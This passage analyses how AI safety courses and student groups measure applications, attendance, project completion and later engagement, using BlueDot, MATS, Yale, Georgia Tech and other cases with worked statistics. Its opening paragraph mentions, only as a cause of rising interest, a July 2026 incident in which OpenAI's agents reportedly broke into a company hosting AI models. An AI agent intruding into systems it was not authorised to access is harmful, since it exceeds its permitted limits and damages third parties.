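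Some of the rise was a response to news. Many applicants told Kairos that recent events had prompted their interest, such as the release of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos or the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. The timing of the rounds may also have contributed. Kairos had warned in January that the spring round would probably be the only one until autumn, so some people who missed it were probably waiting. SPAR's range of projects also changes between rounds, and the spring round was the first to include biosecurity. If the 6,000 are applications to individual projects, there were fewer applicants, and their chance of a place was better than the one in ten or twelve calculated from the totals.

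Two rounds are not enough to establish a trend. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives totals for five consecutive rounds: 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210. Growth to the latest round is 87% from the first round and 152% from the second. Interest in such programmes was already rising before news of the Hugging Face incident, since MATS (2026) produced this analysis on 10 May, two months before the incident.

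To separate outreach from news, an organiser can break the rise down by source. Suppose a student group's applications grow from 60 to 100 in a year when it emails several departments for the first time:

| Source | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 20 | 20 |
| Group's mailing list | 30 | 35 |
| News or web search | 10 | 35 |
| Emails to departments | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 100 |

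The emails account for at most 10 of the 40 extra applications. The true number is probably lower, because some of those students would have found the group through the news, and others might have ignored the email in a quieter year. The group could learn more by emailing half the departments in one term and the other half in the next, then comparing the two halves while the news is the same for both.

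To account for any change in its admission bar, the group could mix applications from both years, remove the dates and ask the same two people to grade them all by the current criteria. If 30 of last year's 60 applicants pass and 35 of this year's 100 do, the number of strong applicants has grown by only 17%, while total applications have grown by 67%.

A rise in applications also needs a comparison group, as a pilot programme for effective altruism university groups shows. CEA gave early support to groups at ten universities, including Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge. Their organisers received mentoring from the summer, a planning retreat in August and a workshop during the autumn term. Applications to the groups' introductory courses averaged 32 per group in autumn 2024, up from 14 the year before.

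CEA acknowledges that it lacks full baseline data, and two of the groups had no applications in 2023. If those two weren't running a course that year, including them makes the 2023 average too low. If that average covers all ten groups, the other eight averaged 17.5 applications. Their growth would then be smaller, though still large, if they also averaged 32 in 2024. CEA doesn't report how applications changed at similar groups without early support. If those groups had also risen from 14 to 24, for example, the support would account for about eight of the 18 extra applications per group.

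## Measuring attendance and completion

Course organisers can record whether participants turn up. In 2022, BlueDot asked facilitators to report attendance on a form after each session, but they usually ignored the form, so staff could only guess how many people had come.

Missing forms can badly distort the attendance rate. Suppose a course has ten discussion groups of eight, and six people attend each group, so true attendance is 75%. If three facilitators don't send in the form and the organiser counts everyone in their groups as absent, attendance appears to be 53% (42 ÷ 80). Leaving out those three groups gives the right answer here (42 ÷ 56), but it would give too high a figure if facilitators tended to skip the form after poorly attended meetings.

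The video-call system that BlueDot built in 2023 removes the need for the form, because participants log in through it to reach their group. A small group without such software can ask the facilitator to tick names in a shared spreadsheet before the meeting ends. Either way, attendance should be recorded by person rather than by group. Participants in BlueDot's March 2024 AI alignment course made 1,052 requests to switch groups, according to *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024). On a register kept by group, someone who meets with another group one week appears absent from their own group and isn't listed in the other.

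### Missing a session and dropping out

For that course, Jones counted an absence whenever a participant missed a scheduled session, even if they caught up with another group that week. He stopped counting absences once a person dropped out. This makes sense for his purpose, which was to see how much disruption no-shows caused, but someone who leaves after week two can have fewer recorded absences than someone who stays to the end and misses three sessions.

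Two curves keep missing and leaving apart. The attendance curve shows the share of starters who came to each session. The retention curve shows the share who came to that session or any later one, and so hadn't yet left. The invented student group from earlier, with its 32 starters, might have these records:

| Meeting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came to this meeting | 30 | 28 | 25 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 19 | 21 |
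| Attendance | 94% | 88% | 78% | 75% | 69% | 66% | 59% | 66% |
| Came to this meeting or a later one | 32 | 31 | 29 | 28 | 26 | 25 | 23 | 21 |
| Retention | 100% | 97% | 91% | 88% | 81% | 78% | 72% | 66% |

Thirteen of the people who started the course missed the seventh meeting. Nine had dropped out, and the other four returned for the eighth. Attendance can therefore rise late in a course, as it did in Germany's summer round, while retention can only fall or stay level.

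The retention curve has two drawbacks. It is incomplete until the course ends, because someone absent in week five may still return. It also treats someone who misses only the last meeting as having left after the seventh. Reich (2014), who studied nine of Harvard's open online courses, avoided the second problem by never counting certificate earners as having left, whatever the date of their last activity.

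In BlueDot's March 2024 round, 26% of participants missed the last learning session, while the average drop-out rate was 17%. If the 17% includes everyone who left at any point, at least 9% of participants missed that session while still on the course. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, also mentions participants who were still working but missed later project sessions because they met their facilitator one-to-one instead or wanted the time for their projects.

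It also helps to separate people who miss some sessions from people who never attend. Professionals in that round attended an average of 7.6 sessions and undergraduates 5.9, a gap of 1.7. Among those who came at least once, the averages were 8.5 and 7.6, a gap of 0.9. About half of the difference therefore came from people who never attended, roughly 11% of the professionals and 22% of the undergraduates. Better meetings wouldn't have kept those people, but asking them to reconfirm just before the start might have freed some places for others.

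### BlueDot's rounds in 2023 and 2024

BlueDot has published attendance or project figures for four rounds of its courses. In each, participants spent several weeks on readings and discussion (the learning phase), then a few weeks on a project.

| Round | Attended the last learning session | Submitted a project | Projects rated high-quality | Participants with a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
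| AI alignment, February 2023 | about 44% | 17% | not given | not given |
| Pandemics, October 2023 | 62% | 25% | not given | not given |
| AI alignment, March 2024 | 71% or 74% | 36% | 42% | 15% |
| AI alignment, June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 56% | 28% |

Jones's reviews give different figures for attendance at session 8 of the March 2024 round. His earlier review gives 54%, while his review of the June round gives 71% and compares it with 67% in June. The March course had only seven learning sessions, so session 8 was the first project session. The 71% is probably a revised figure for the end of the learning phase, perhaps with the opening icebreaker counted as a session. The earlier review put attendance at session 7 at 74%. By that review's numbering, attendance at session 8 rose from 54% to 67% between the rounds. An organiser can avoid this confusion by naming the session ("last learning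 session") as well as numbering it.

The rise from 44% in 2023 is also uncertain. That figure is an estimate from before BlueDot Impact tracked attendance, and BlueDot says people's own reports were patchy then. If staff counted some of the missing reports as absences, part of the rise came from better records.

### What 67% means for each session

A course's length affects how many people reach the end, so it is useful to convert the final figure into a rate per session. Between session 1 and session 8 there are seven steps. If everyone attended session 1 and attendance then shrank by the same proportion each time, the rate r satisfies

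r⁷ = 0.67, so r = 0.67^(1/7) ≈ 0.944

If a course loses a third of its people by week eight at a steady rate, attendance at each session is about 94% of attendance at the one before. That is a loss of about one person in 18 each week, which no single facilitator would notice.

In June, BlueDot added a learning session on making models harder to misuse and keeping them under control. The same calculation helps estimate how much the extra session may have lowered attendance. If attendance at the end of March's seven-session learning phase was 71%, the retention rate from one session to the next was 0.71^(1/6), which is also about 0.944. One more session at that rate would reduce attendance from 71% to 67%, so the longer course could explain the whole fall. If attendance was 74%, an extra session would reduce it to about 70%, leaving roughly half of the fall unexplained. Jones thinks the additional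 week probably did reduce attendance. He also thinks it plausible that the June course retained people better, since they stayed a week longer, but he notes that nobody knows what attendance would have been without the new session.

Attendance did not fall at a constant rate, though. In March, 93% of confirmed participants attended the icebreaker, 75% attended session 6 and 74% attended session 7. Attendance then fell by more than a quarter in one week, to 54% at the first project session, and was 39% at the last. The average retention of about 91% per session from session 1 to session 11 obscures that drop.

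### Why more people submitted projects

BlueDot caused some of that loss by moving participants into new groups with people working on similar topics for the project phase in March. BlueDot Impact (2024) later called this a mistake because it confused participants and separated them from people they had been meeting for eight weeks. Several facilitators agreed, and one reported much higher attrition in the new groups.

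In June BlueDot kept the groups together, provided templates for proposals and write-ups, asked participants to set themselves goals at each session, and published good projects from March as examples. The share of participants who submitted a project rose from 36% to 50%. Jones suspects that the redesign helped but isn't sure which part did. There is a little separate evidence for keeping groups together. BlueDot had already tried it on its governance course that spring, and early analysis suggested that more people carried on into the project phase.

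BlueDot also rewrote its application form and replaced its adverts between the two rounds, so the June participants may have been keener from the start. The 36% was still rising when Jones first published it because people were submitting late, and he expected it to rise by another one to three percentage points. A fixed cut-off, such as four weeks after the last session, would make rounds easier to compare.

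The fall in attendance from 71% to 67% may be due to chance, but the increase in projects from 36% to 50% is probably real, whatever caused it. Jones gives percentages without the number of participants. If each round had 300 participants, the fall in attendance would be about one standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance, while the increase in projects would be more than three.

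In March, 36% of participants submitted a project and 42% of those projects were rated high-quality, so 15% of participants submitted a high-quality project. In June, the submission rate was 50% and the high-quality share was 56%, which raised the overall figure to 28%. The submission rate grew by a factor of 1.39 and the high-quality share by 1.33, so the two contributed about equally to the increase. BlueDot's standard for "high-quality" is demanding. The work must be new, clearly communicated, directly relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to others. But June was the first round for which BlueDot formally recruited project judges, having previously relied on its own staff, contacts and some facilitators. The new judges may have been more generous. BlueDot could check this by having them score a sample of March projects without seeing the dates or the original ratings.

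The 17% from February 2023 is a poor starting point for the series because BlueDot was trying projects for the first time, and they were more about career planning than research.

BlueDot doesn't appear to have published attendance or project rates for any round since June 2024. Its review of a short course for operations staff in May 2025 (BlueDot Impact, 2025) gives participants' ratings (86% awarded five stars) and the number who said they would apply for AI safety jobs (nine), but not attendance. Its courses have since become shorter and much more frequent, so the 2024 rates may no longer hold.

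### Disbanding thin groups

As attendance falls, some discussion groups become too small for a good discussion. BlueDot disbands these and moves the remaining members elsewhere. This can change the measured attendance rate even if nobody behaves differently.

Suppose 40 people start in five groups of eight. By week five, six people still come to each of four groups and two come to the fifth, so attendance is 65% (26 ÷ 40). The organiser disbands the fifth group, finds new groups for its two regulars and takes its six absentees off the register. The next week the same 26 people come, but attendance is now 76% (26 ÷ 34).

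Disbanding a group can also change whether its members attend. The two regulars may attend more often because they enjoy a fuller group, or one of them may be unable to make the new time. In the second case, attendance falls to 63% of the original 40 but stays at 76% of those on the register (25 ÷ 33). Rates calculated from the current register therefore won't show any harm from disbanding groups, though some participants and facilitators told BlueDot that they found the moves frustrating.

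Removing inactive people has the same effect. In March 2024 Jones set up an automatic rule that removed anyone who missed two sessions in a row. A bug also removed some people who hadn't, and he saw no clear drop in absences afterwards. An organiser who uses such a rule should divide by the number of people who started, including those who left, moved or were asked to go, and report the number removed next to the rate.

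### Split, intensive and self-paced courses

If some participants drop out after each session, a shorter course will have a higher completion rate even if its meetings are no better. If 94.4% of participants return for each following session, 67% of starters would attend the last of eight sessions, but 79% would attend the last of five. BlueDot's AGI Strategy course now has five units, so the retention rate per session is a fairer way to compare it with the 2024 alignment course.

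One local group split its eight-week introductory courses, some on effective altruism and some on AI safety, into two four-week halves and advertised only the first. Of the 82 people who finished the first half, 51 (62%) also finished the second. The organiser guessed that advertising a smaller commitment had raised applications by 10% to 20%.

If the split brings 15% more applicants and they behave like the others, it will increase the number who finish all eight weeks only if fewer than about 71% (0.62 × 1.15) of those who get halfway through an ordinary course would finish it. At BlueDot's June rate, about 79% would still be attending four sessions later, which suggests that the split loses some people who would otherwise have stayed. The comparison is loose because BlueDot's participants had been through a selective application process and attending a session isn't the same as finishing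 the course. The split also produces more people who have done four weeks, which a group that mainly wants to introduce the subject may prefer.

The organiser warned that the data were poor. Results ranged from 30% in one programme to 83% in another, so the 62% depends heavily on how many people took each programme. The group also kept no good record of who stopped halfway and came back in a later term. The organiser had the impression that most people who stopped didn't come back, even when they had seemed excited, perhaps because they expected the next term to be less busy and it wasn't.

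The 30% came from a programme that packed its first half into a single week, and the 83% from one that met weekly throughout. The intensive version seemed to attract more applicants, but participants told the organiser they were exhausted by the end. The switch to weekly meetings may also have lost people who had set aside only the first week. We can infer little from this about a course that is intensive throughout, like BlueDot's five-day version, because it has no later half to skip. Its completion rate might be high because people have less time to fall ill, change jobs or lose interest, or because it attracts people who find it easier to commit. A fair comparison would randomly assign applicants who could manage either format to one of the two.

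Self-paced courses have no meetings, so organisers rely on records of activity, such as the readings that a participant ticks off. These miss people who read an article but don't tick the box, and BlueDot's course website sometimes lost the ticks as well. Self-paced courses also need a deadline, because a person who stopped in March could start again in July. Ruzuku, which provides online course software, reports a 53.4% completion rate for scheduled group courses. It warns that its records don't prove why students finish. The records are also weak evidence about AI safety courses, since many of Ruzuku's courses probably charge a fee and people choose their own format.

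### Open online courses as a baseline

Jones compared BlueDot's 74% completion rate with rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week online courses. Most of those figures come from massive open online courses, which anyone can join with a few clicks. Jordan's *Massive open online course completion rates revisited* found that the share of enrolled students who finished ranged from 0.7% to 52.1% across 221 such courses, with a median of 12.6%.

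The completion rate depends heavily on who counts as a student. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analysed every open course that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran on the edX platform up to May 2018. On average, 52% of people who registered for a course never opened it. The table shows the paper's completion figures for 2017–18 and a completion rate for all registrations, calculated from the paper's enrolment counts.

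| Denominator | Number | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations | at least 1.7 million | under 2% |
| Opened the course | 980,589 | 3% |
| Said in a survey that they intended to complete | 42,005 | 15% |
| Paid for the certificate track | 46,326 | 46% |

Paying and non-paying learners had the same lectures and assignments, but only about 1% of those who opened a course without paying completed it. Paying learners were 5% of those who opened a course and accounted for 70% of completions. Payment probably attracts people who already mean to finish and also gives them a reason to carry on. To give participants such a reason, one part-time AI safety programme in Australia takes a deposit of A$150 from each of them and returns A$165 to those who attend at least 10 of 14 sessions and complete a project.

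People's stated intentions are a weaker guide to completion. In the nine Harvard courses, Reich found that an average of 22% of those who planned to earn a certificate did so, compared with 6% of those who planned only to browse. Even the 22% is partly due to who answered the survey. Only 27% of registrants replied, and their average completion rate, whatever their plans, was about 17%, compared with 6% for all registrants. *Uncovering MOOC completion* (Celik and Çağıltay, 2024), which covered four courses on another platform, also found much higher rates when counting only people who intended to finish, though many of them still dropped out.

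BlueDot's participants had written an application, passed a selection process and submitted the times when they could meet. They were much more like the MOOC students who paid than those who clicked "register", so the paying students' 46% is a better comparison than the 2% to 15% for people who registered. The measures also differ, because BlueDot's 74% is attendance at one session, while the MOOC figures count people who passed the course. Jones's other comparison, with university tutorials, is closer because it also uses attendance, at 30% to 60%. BlueDot's 74% is still higher, but the gap is far smaller than the one with MOOCs, and some of it must come from selecting keen people.

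The MOOC data are more useful for showing when people drop out. Reich found that even among students who planned to finish, numbers fell sharply in the first 1% to 2% of the course. Departures then slowed for a long stretch before rising again in the second half. Half of these students had left by 35% of the way through. Organisers who want to keep people should therefore pay close attention to the first meeting, the days before it, and any point where the format changes.

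### What completion leaves out

Even within one round, completion can mean several things. In BlueDot's March 2024 round, 74% of participants attended the last learning session, 39% attended the last project session, 36% submitted a project and about 30% missed no more than one session. BlueDot gave certificates to people who attended almost all the learning sessions, and to people who attended most of them and submitted a project of at least moderate quality. The *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* requires both attendance and a project. Under that rule, at most 36% of BlueDot's March participants could have completed the course.

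None of these rates measures learning. A participant can sit through eight discussions without doing the reading, or leave after week four having learned what she came for. BlueDot added comprehension questions in June 2024, but participants marked their own answers. Staff also interviewed many participants and found that most could recall the gist of the main techniques, though people who agree to an interview probably paid more attention than other participants. A short test with the same questions at the start and end of the course would be better evidence, especially if some dropouts took it too.

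Finishing a course also doesn't show that people have become motivated to work on the problem. In the June round, half the participants submitted a project, but Jones rated the course's effect on motivation as only okay. He found that participants commonly failed to grasp how bad a catastrophe could be or misunderstood which kinds of work BlueDot considered important.

Completion can be a misleading guide to what people do next. In March, 27% of PhD students submitted a high-quality project, but only 6% of postdocs and professors did. Jones thinks this is because PhD students had more flexible time and were used to this kind of work. Some participants in senior jobs said they didn't need a project because they were already doing something similar at work, and one person in national security did a project there but wasn't allowed to share it. A record of submitted projects doesn't distinguish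 these people from participants who lost interest.

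## Measuring serious engagement in student groups

Someone who finishes an introductory course may not look for a job for another two or three years. A student group that wants to know sooner whether its courses move people toward full-time work has to count what they do in the meantime. The most useful evidence is serious engagement, meaning demanding, observable action after the course, such as finishing a research project or running a discussion group. Demanding actions are better evidence than quick ones because few people with only a mild interest will give up much of their free time.

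The table ranks common measures from the cheapest for the student to the most expensive. The hours are rough estimates.

| Measure | Cost to the student | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the group's chat channel | A minute | Very easily: hardly anyone leaves, so the total only grows |
| One-to-one meeting with an organiser | Half an hour | Easily: the count depends on how many meetings organisers offer |
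| Coming to a second event | 1–2 hours | Easily: people come for the dinner or with a friend |
| Applying to a research programme | 2–10 hours | Fairly easily: one person can send several hurried applications |
| Advanced reading group for a term | 10–20 hours | Fairly easily: people can attend without reading |
| Weekend workshop or retreat | 15–30 hours | Fairly easily: travel and meals are often free, and someone else picks who goes |
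| Organising for a term | 50–150 hours | Less easily, but some people do it for their friends or their CV |
| Finished research project | 50–200 hours | Less easily if the write-up is public, though a mentor may have done much of the work |

The activities in the first three rows take too little effort to count as serious engagement, though a group may still want to track them for planning. The number of one-to-one meetings is especially misleading, because it may double when organisers offer twice as many, without any student becoming keener. A more informative measure is the number of students who ask for a second meeting or do what they agreed to do at the first.

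Getting into a research programme is better evidence of serious engagement than applying to one, but admission also depends on how competitive the programme is. A commenter on *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* argued that SPAR, a part-time programme, is now so competitive that even impressive first-year students have a fairly low chance of getting in, and that such students need three years or more to reach an organisation doing good research. A group should therefore record the programme's overall acceptance rate alongside its own members' rate.

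All these measures miss people who work alone. Elva Retnawati, who studied participation data at universities, warns that students who learn through reflection or independent study can look disengaged, according to Times Higher Education's *Tracking student engagement data 'complex and contested'*. A student who spends the spring teaching herself machine learning looks the same in a group's records as one who has forgotten the course. Groups could find some of these people by sending former participants a short message each term asking what they have done since.

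### The "highly engaged" label

Effective altruism groups often combine such signs into a single label, the "highly engaged EA" or HEA. CEA (2021) applied it to people who are motivated partly by impartial concern for others, think very carefully about how best to help, and take significant action. Organisers can observe only the action and have to guess at the other two. *A model for engagement growth in universities* uses the same label for people who give most of their energy to the movement's causes. A second-year student with a full timetable who runs a reading group might meet the first definition but not the second.

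CEA still counts highly engaged members at the university groups it supports. Li and colleagues report that the number rose from 36 in 2024 to 84 in 2025 at groups in its pilot programme, and from about 200 to about 275 at groups in its larger programme. For every 100 people who graduated from an introductory course, the pilot groups had 32 highly engaged members in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Some of those members probably took the course in an earlier year or never took it, so these figures aren't conversion rates.

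The main criticism is that the label becomes a target. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* argues that highly engaged people are easy to count, while a civil servant who takes the ideas seriously without joining anything is hard to notice. Organisers who know that others will judge them by the count will spend their time on whoever agrees fastest. In the essay's example, two students attend a first session. Alice, who has heard many strange ideas, disputes the assumptions, gets a polite non-answer and leaves. Bob is looking for a purpose and is delighted to find one. The group's count goes up by one, though Alice may have been better at working out which problems matter. The organisers are unlikely to learn why she left, since she has no obligation to tell them.

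The essay concedes that the label suits AI safety better than most causes, on the grounds that one person working on the problem is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who only think it is important. This claim is about research, and the essay expresses doubt that it holds in government, so the criticism still applies to a group that runs a policy course.

Some students are strongly put off when they learn that a committee has logged their conversations in a database without asking. Organisers can avoid this by telling students what the group records, and by recording only what they did and when, such as "joined the spring reading group", rather than how persuadable they seemed.

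### Large introductory intakes at Harvard and MIT

*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how the two groups grew in three months in autumn 2022 from about 15 students who read papers together into two large organisations. More than 230 people applied for the introductory course, and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly groups. About 60 (46% of those enrolled) were still attending when the organisers wrote the update. Participants did the readings during the two-hour meetings, so homework can't explain the drop in attendance. Nearly all the facilitators had research experience in the field.

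Far more people dropped out at MIT than at Harvard, which the combined retention rate of 46% doesn't show. If the two universities had enrolled equal numbers and Harvard had kept 60% of its participants, MIT would have kept about 32%. The organisers suggested that MIT lost more people because it had no office, started later, attracted fewer groups of friends and had students who disliked the reading-group format. They planned to address all four problems the next term. That was sensible for the students, but if retention improved, nobody would be able to tell which change had helped.

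The organisers also concluded that they had put too much effort into introductory teaching. They had planned to spend more time on machine learning skills and research, but changed course when more strong applicants appeared than they expected. At MIT they ran no advanced meetings for already engaged students until late in the term. A group that offers nothing after the introductory course will record little serious engagement, however keen its members are. Organisers should therefore note how many places each later activity had, because five people in a reading group with room for six is a different result from five in one with room for 30.

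Some of the later activities were less substantial than you would guess from their headcounts. The groups paired 20 students with research mentors, but the programme started in late October and most students did little research. One organiser wrote in the comments that the value was mostly in learning, and that he had told students some of the projects probably wouldn't be useful for AI safety. Two retreats drew 85 people, but that figure includes facilitators, mentors and guests from AI companies, so fewer than 85 students gave up a weekend. Several participants left the retreats saying they were much more likely to pursue a career in the field, but saying so didn't commit them to anything.

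### Goals set in advance at British Columbia

Lucy and Josh, who founded UBC AI Safety at the University of British Columbia in their final year, wrote down four goals before the first term began. They wanted to get one to three students really excited about AI safety, have high-quality conversations about it every week, and be visible enough on campus for interested people to find them. The fourth goal was that within two years, at least four people would be working on AI safety because of the group and at least 15 would take the idea more seriously.

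Setting goals beforehand stops a group from judging itself by whichever number turned out best. But the founders admit that theirs weren't well specified, and ask in a footnote what "really excited", "high-quality" and "working on AI safety" meant. Even the fourth goal, the only one with a deadline, depends on knowing that people took up the work because of the group. Two people could separately check a version such as "by April, three students who hadn't heard of the group in September have each finished a project or led four meetings".

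Interest in the group easily exceeded its first-year expectations. About 50 people took part in its programmes, more than 150 joined its online chat, and the leadership team grew to 12. The founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guess that the group influenced at least some of them. Josh had still expected more, because he believed many students put so little thought into their careers that strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect them.

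He tested this by asking participants in the first term's technical course to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 among 22 people at the first session and 3.69 among 16 at the last, and the median was 3.5 both times. Lucy and Josh read this as a modest effect at most.

There may have been no effect at all. The first set of answers adds up to 75 points (22 × 3.41) and the last to 59 (16 × 3.69). If the 16 people were all among the original 22, the other six people could have contributed the remaining 16 points, an average of 2.7 each. The average would then have risen only because the less interested people had left, without anyone changing their mind. Josh couldn't compare each person's two scores because the answers were anonymous. He could have done so, and kept the answers anonymous, by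 asking everyone to put the same invented code word on both forms.

Measures that required more effort from participants gave a clearer picture of their engagement. When the group offered an optional project during a week without classes, a few participants expressed interest but nobody did one. A one-day project event just before final exams attracted two people. Only one person from the first term's course wanted to facilitate in the second. The founders acknowledge that the timing explains part of this, so the low numbers don't prove that participants lacked interest. But they do show that a group can infer little from participants saying they are interested.

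The group's course in machine learning skills went better. It accepted 15 people from 26 applications and met for four hours every Thursday evening for seven weeks, and few participants dropped out. But they got only halfway through the first chapter of the curriculum, so attendance alone would have overstated how much they covered.

### Concentrating on a few people at Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative had its best year in 2025–26, when more than 15 members moved into outside fellowships and jobs. Its organisers call the year an outlier. They ran technical and policy versions of an introductory course in both terms.

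| Course | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn | 150 | about 58 | 39% |
| Policy, autumn | 94 | about 22 | 23% |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 | 78% |

About 169 people were accepted. Discussion groups ended at roughly 50% of their starting size in the technical course and 85% in the policy course, so about 100 people would have remained at the end if everyone accepted had started. The organisers also count 50 to 100 active members.

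The 15 placements are 9% of the people accepted, 15% of the estimated 100 who stayed, or 15% to 30% of active members. None of these is a proper conversion rate, because the people placed may have joined in earlier years or never taken the course. The placements also vary in kind, and include full-time fellowships, grants, a state legislature and SPAR's part-time projects.

The organisers' main advice is to invest heavily in a few highly motivated people. Their three success stories all began with personal contact. One student was helping to run the group within about a week of having dinner with an organiser, and is now chief of staff at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. By contrast, about 40 people joined self-directed groups for learning technical skills, with mentoring only on request, and two of them (5%) still work with the Initiative. That figure only measures who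 stayed with the Initiative, and some of the others may be using those skills elsewhere.

Projects within the group also produced little. The organisers expect two of the six to lead to something publishable, and both are well behind schedule. They think the wrong people joined the projects because it was easy to say yes at the start and do little afterwards. They now choose new organisers through a two-week trial, which shows them who answers messages, finishes tasks and puts in substantial time. Like the measures in the table, the trial relies on watching people do some of the work instead of asking whether they would like to.

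Concentrating on a few people makes the group's figures harder to interpret. The organisers pick out promising members, then refer them to opportunities, recommend them for projects and encourage them to aim higher. If those members do well, the organisers may have spotted talent or may have helped them succeed. The organisers acknowledge that raising someone's ambitions is often a self-fulfilling prophecy. To test how well it spots talent, a group would have to record its predictions early, including predictions about some people who then receive no special attention.

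### Which early signals predict engagement?

The Georgia Tech organisers report that nearly everyone in the group who completed a competitive fellowship, or who seems likely to stay in AI safety, showed interest early on. This isn't enough reason to ignore latecomers, because it describes only the people who succeeded. If 14 of 15 successful members had shown interest in their first month, and so had 56 people who later drifted away, the success rate among those who showed early interest would be 14 out of 70, or 20%. To know whether early interest is a good signal, an organiser also needs the success rate among people who didn't show it.

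Yale's effective altruism group had been unusual in advocating a selective introductory course, but its organisers noticed that a few people they had barely admitted became extremely involved. McCurdy and Woodside tested the admissions scores in the group's study, *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive*. The study made its comparison in the right direction, starting with applications and following people forward.

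Interviewers had rated each applicant from 1 to 5 on six qualities and added up the ratings. For four intakes, from spring 2019 to summer 2020, McCurdy and Woodside later ranked the admitted people by engagement. People who became president of the group ranked highest, followed in order by those who joined its executive team, those who facilitated the course, those who attended at least three later events or meetings, and those who attended one. People who dropped out and never returned ranked lowest.

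They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rho, which runs from 1 when the rankings agree completely to −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

If five people ranked 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th at interview and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in engagement, the squared differences in rank would add up to 4, and rho would be 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Yale's results were far lower.

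| Intake | People interviewed | Rho | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

Each interval is too wide for a single intake to show whether the score was useful or harmful. Combining the four intakes gives a more precise estimate, with an average of about −0.05 and a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.2 if each had about 15 admitted people. The scores therefore probably had little connection with later engagement among the people Yale admitted.

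The scores may still have been useful for deciding whom to admit. Two commenters, Moss and Rhys-Bernard, pointed out that the study covers only people who scored well enough to get in. Selection like this shrinks a correlation within the selected group. For example, height has little to do with pay among professional basketball players because nearly all the short players were ruled out long before, but teams still have good reason to prefer tall ones. If Yale's scores had a correlation of 0.4 with engagement among all 40 people interviewed in summer 2020, the correlation would be only about 0.23 among the top 15, assuming bell-shaped scores and admission by score alone.

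McCurdy and Woodside replied that in the two spring intakes they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. This only partly answers the objection, because admitting 15 of 22 interviewees would still reduce a correlation of 0.4 to about 0.29. Adding the rejected applicants to the analysis wouldn't solve this. The course itself probably makes people more engaged, and rejection may discourage applicants, so high scorers would look more engaged even if the scores had no predictive value. The organisers knew of only about three rejected applicants who later got involved, and all of them had reapplied and taken the course.

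That autumn Yale admitted everyone it interviewed, which would allow a much better test. Its decision to stop selecting by score was reasonable even though the study was weak. Interviews take time and can be biased, and after two years the organisers had no evidence that theirs helped. A group with far more applicants than places would still need some way to choose, and the study provides no evidence that Yale's scores would do worse than a lottery.

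The effective altruism group at the London School of Economics ran a similar analysis and included rejected applicants when it measured engagement. Its total scores didn't predict engagement either. Scores from a group interview, in which four to six applicants discussed a reading together, did predict how well people later contributed to the course's discussions, which makes sense because the interview closely resembled the course. But the group tested many combinations of scores on one small intake, so a few results are likely to have appeared by chance. Some were odd, such as less engagement among applicants it had rated as more committed. The group also measured engagement only while the course was running.

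Engagement with a student group is also an imperfect outcome to predict, because it excludes people who leave the group and do useful work elsewhere. McCurdy and Woodside recognised this and planned to survey former participants at least a year after the course.

### Why one year's placements can't rank groups

If a group has 30 completers in a year and three move into fellowships or jobs, its placement rate is 10%. But another intake recruited and taught the same way might have produced one placement or six. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result.

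The simplest textbook formula would put the lower limit here at −1%, which is impossible. Wilson's interval works better for small numbers. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of people and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 3 out of 30, the centre is 0.145 and the margin 0.111, so the interval runs from about 3.5% to 26%. The table gives the same calculation for other results.

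| Placements | Completers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0% | 0% to 11% |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 3.5% to 26% |
| 6 | 30 | 20% | 10% to 37% |
| 12 | 120 | 10% | 6% to 17% |

The difference between the group that placed three people and the one that placed six could easily be due to chance. If both had a true placement rate of 15%, a gap of three or more would still appear in more than a third of years. A funder would need about 200 completers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 10% and 20%. At 30 a year, that would take almost seven years, by which time both groups would have different organisers and probably different courses.

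Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if each person's outcome were independent of everyone else's. But students join with friends, share a facilitator and hear about the same openings. If one student gets a fellowship, their friends become more likely to apply.

Groups are also more likely to write about a good year than a dull one. A group with a steady true placement rate of 10% and 30 completers a year has about a 62% chance of placing five or more people in at least one year out of five. If it publishes only that year, its reported rate will be 17% or higher. Georgia Tech's organisers were right to label their year an outlier, and their group will probably place fewer people the following year even if it is run just as well.

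Pooling several years helps, as the last row of the table shows, provided the definition of a placement stays the same. Looking at earlier stages also helps, because differences there can be large enough to detect in small groups. In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT organisers also ran two AI governance groups, which kept 14 of their 15 participants, compared with about 60 of 130 on the introductory course. The confidence intervals for these retention rates are 70% to 99% and 38% to 55%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The governance participants may have been keener from the start, and a larger sample wouldn't show whether they were.

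## Counting alumni who reach full-time work

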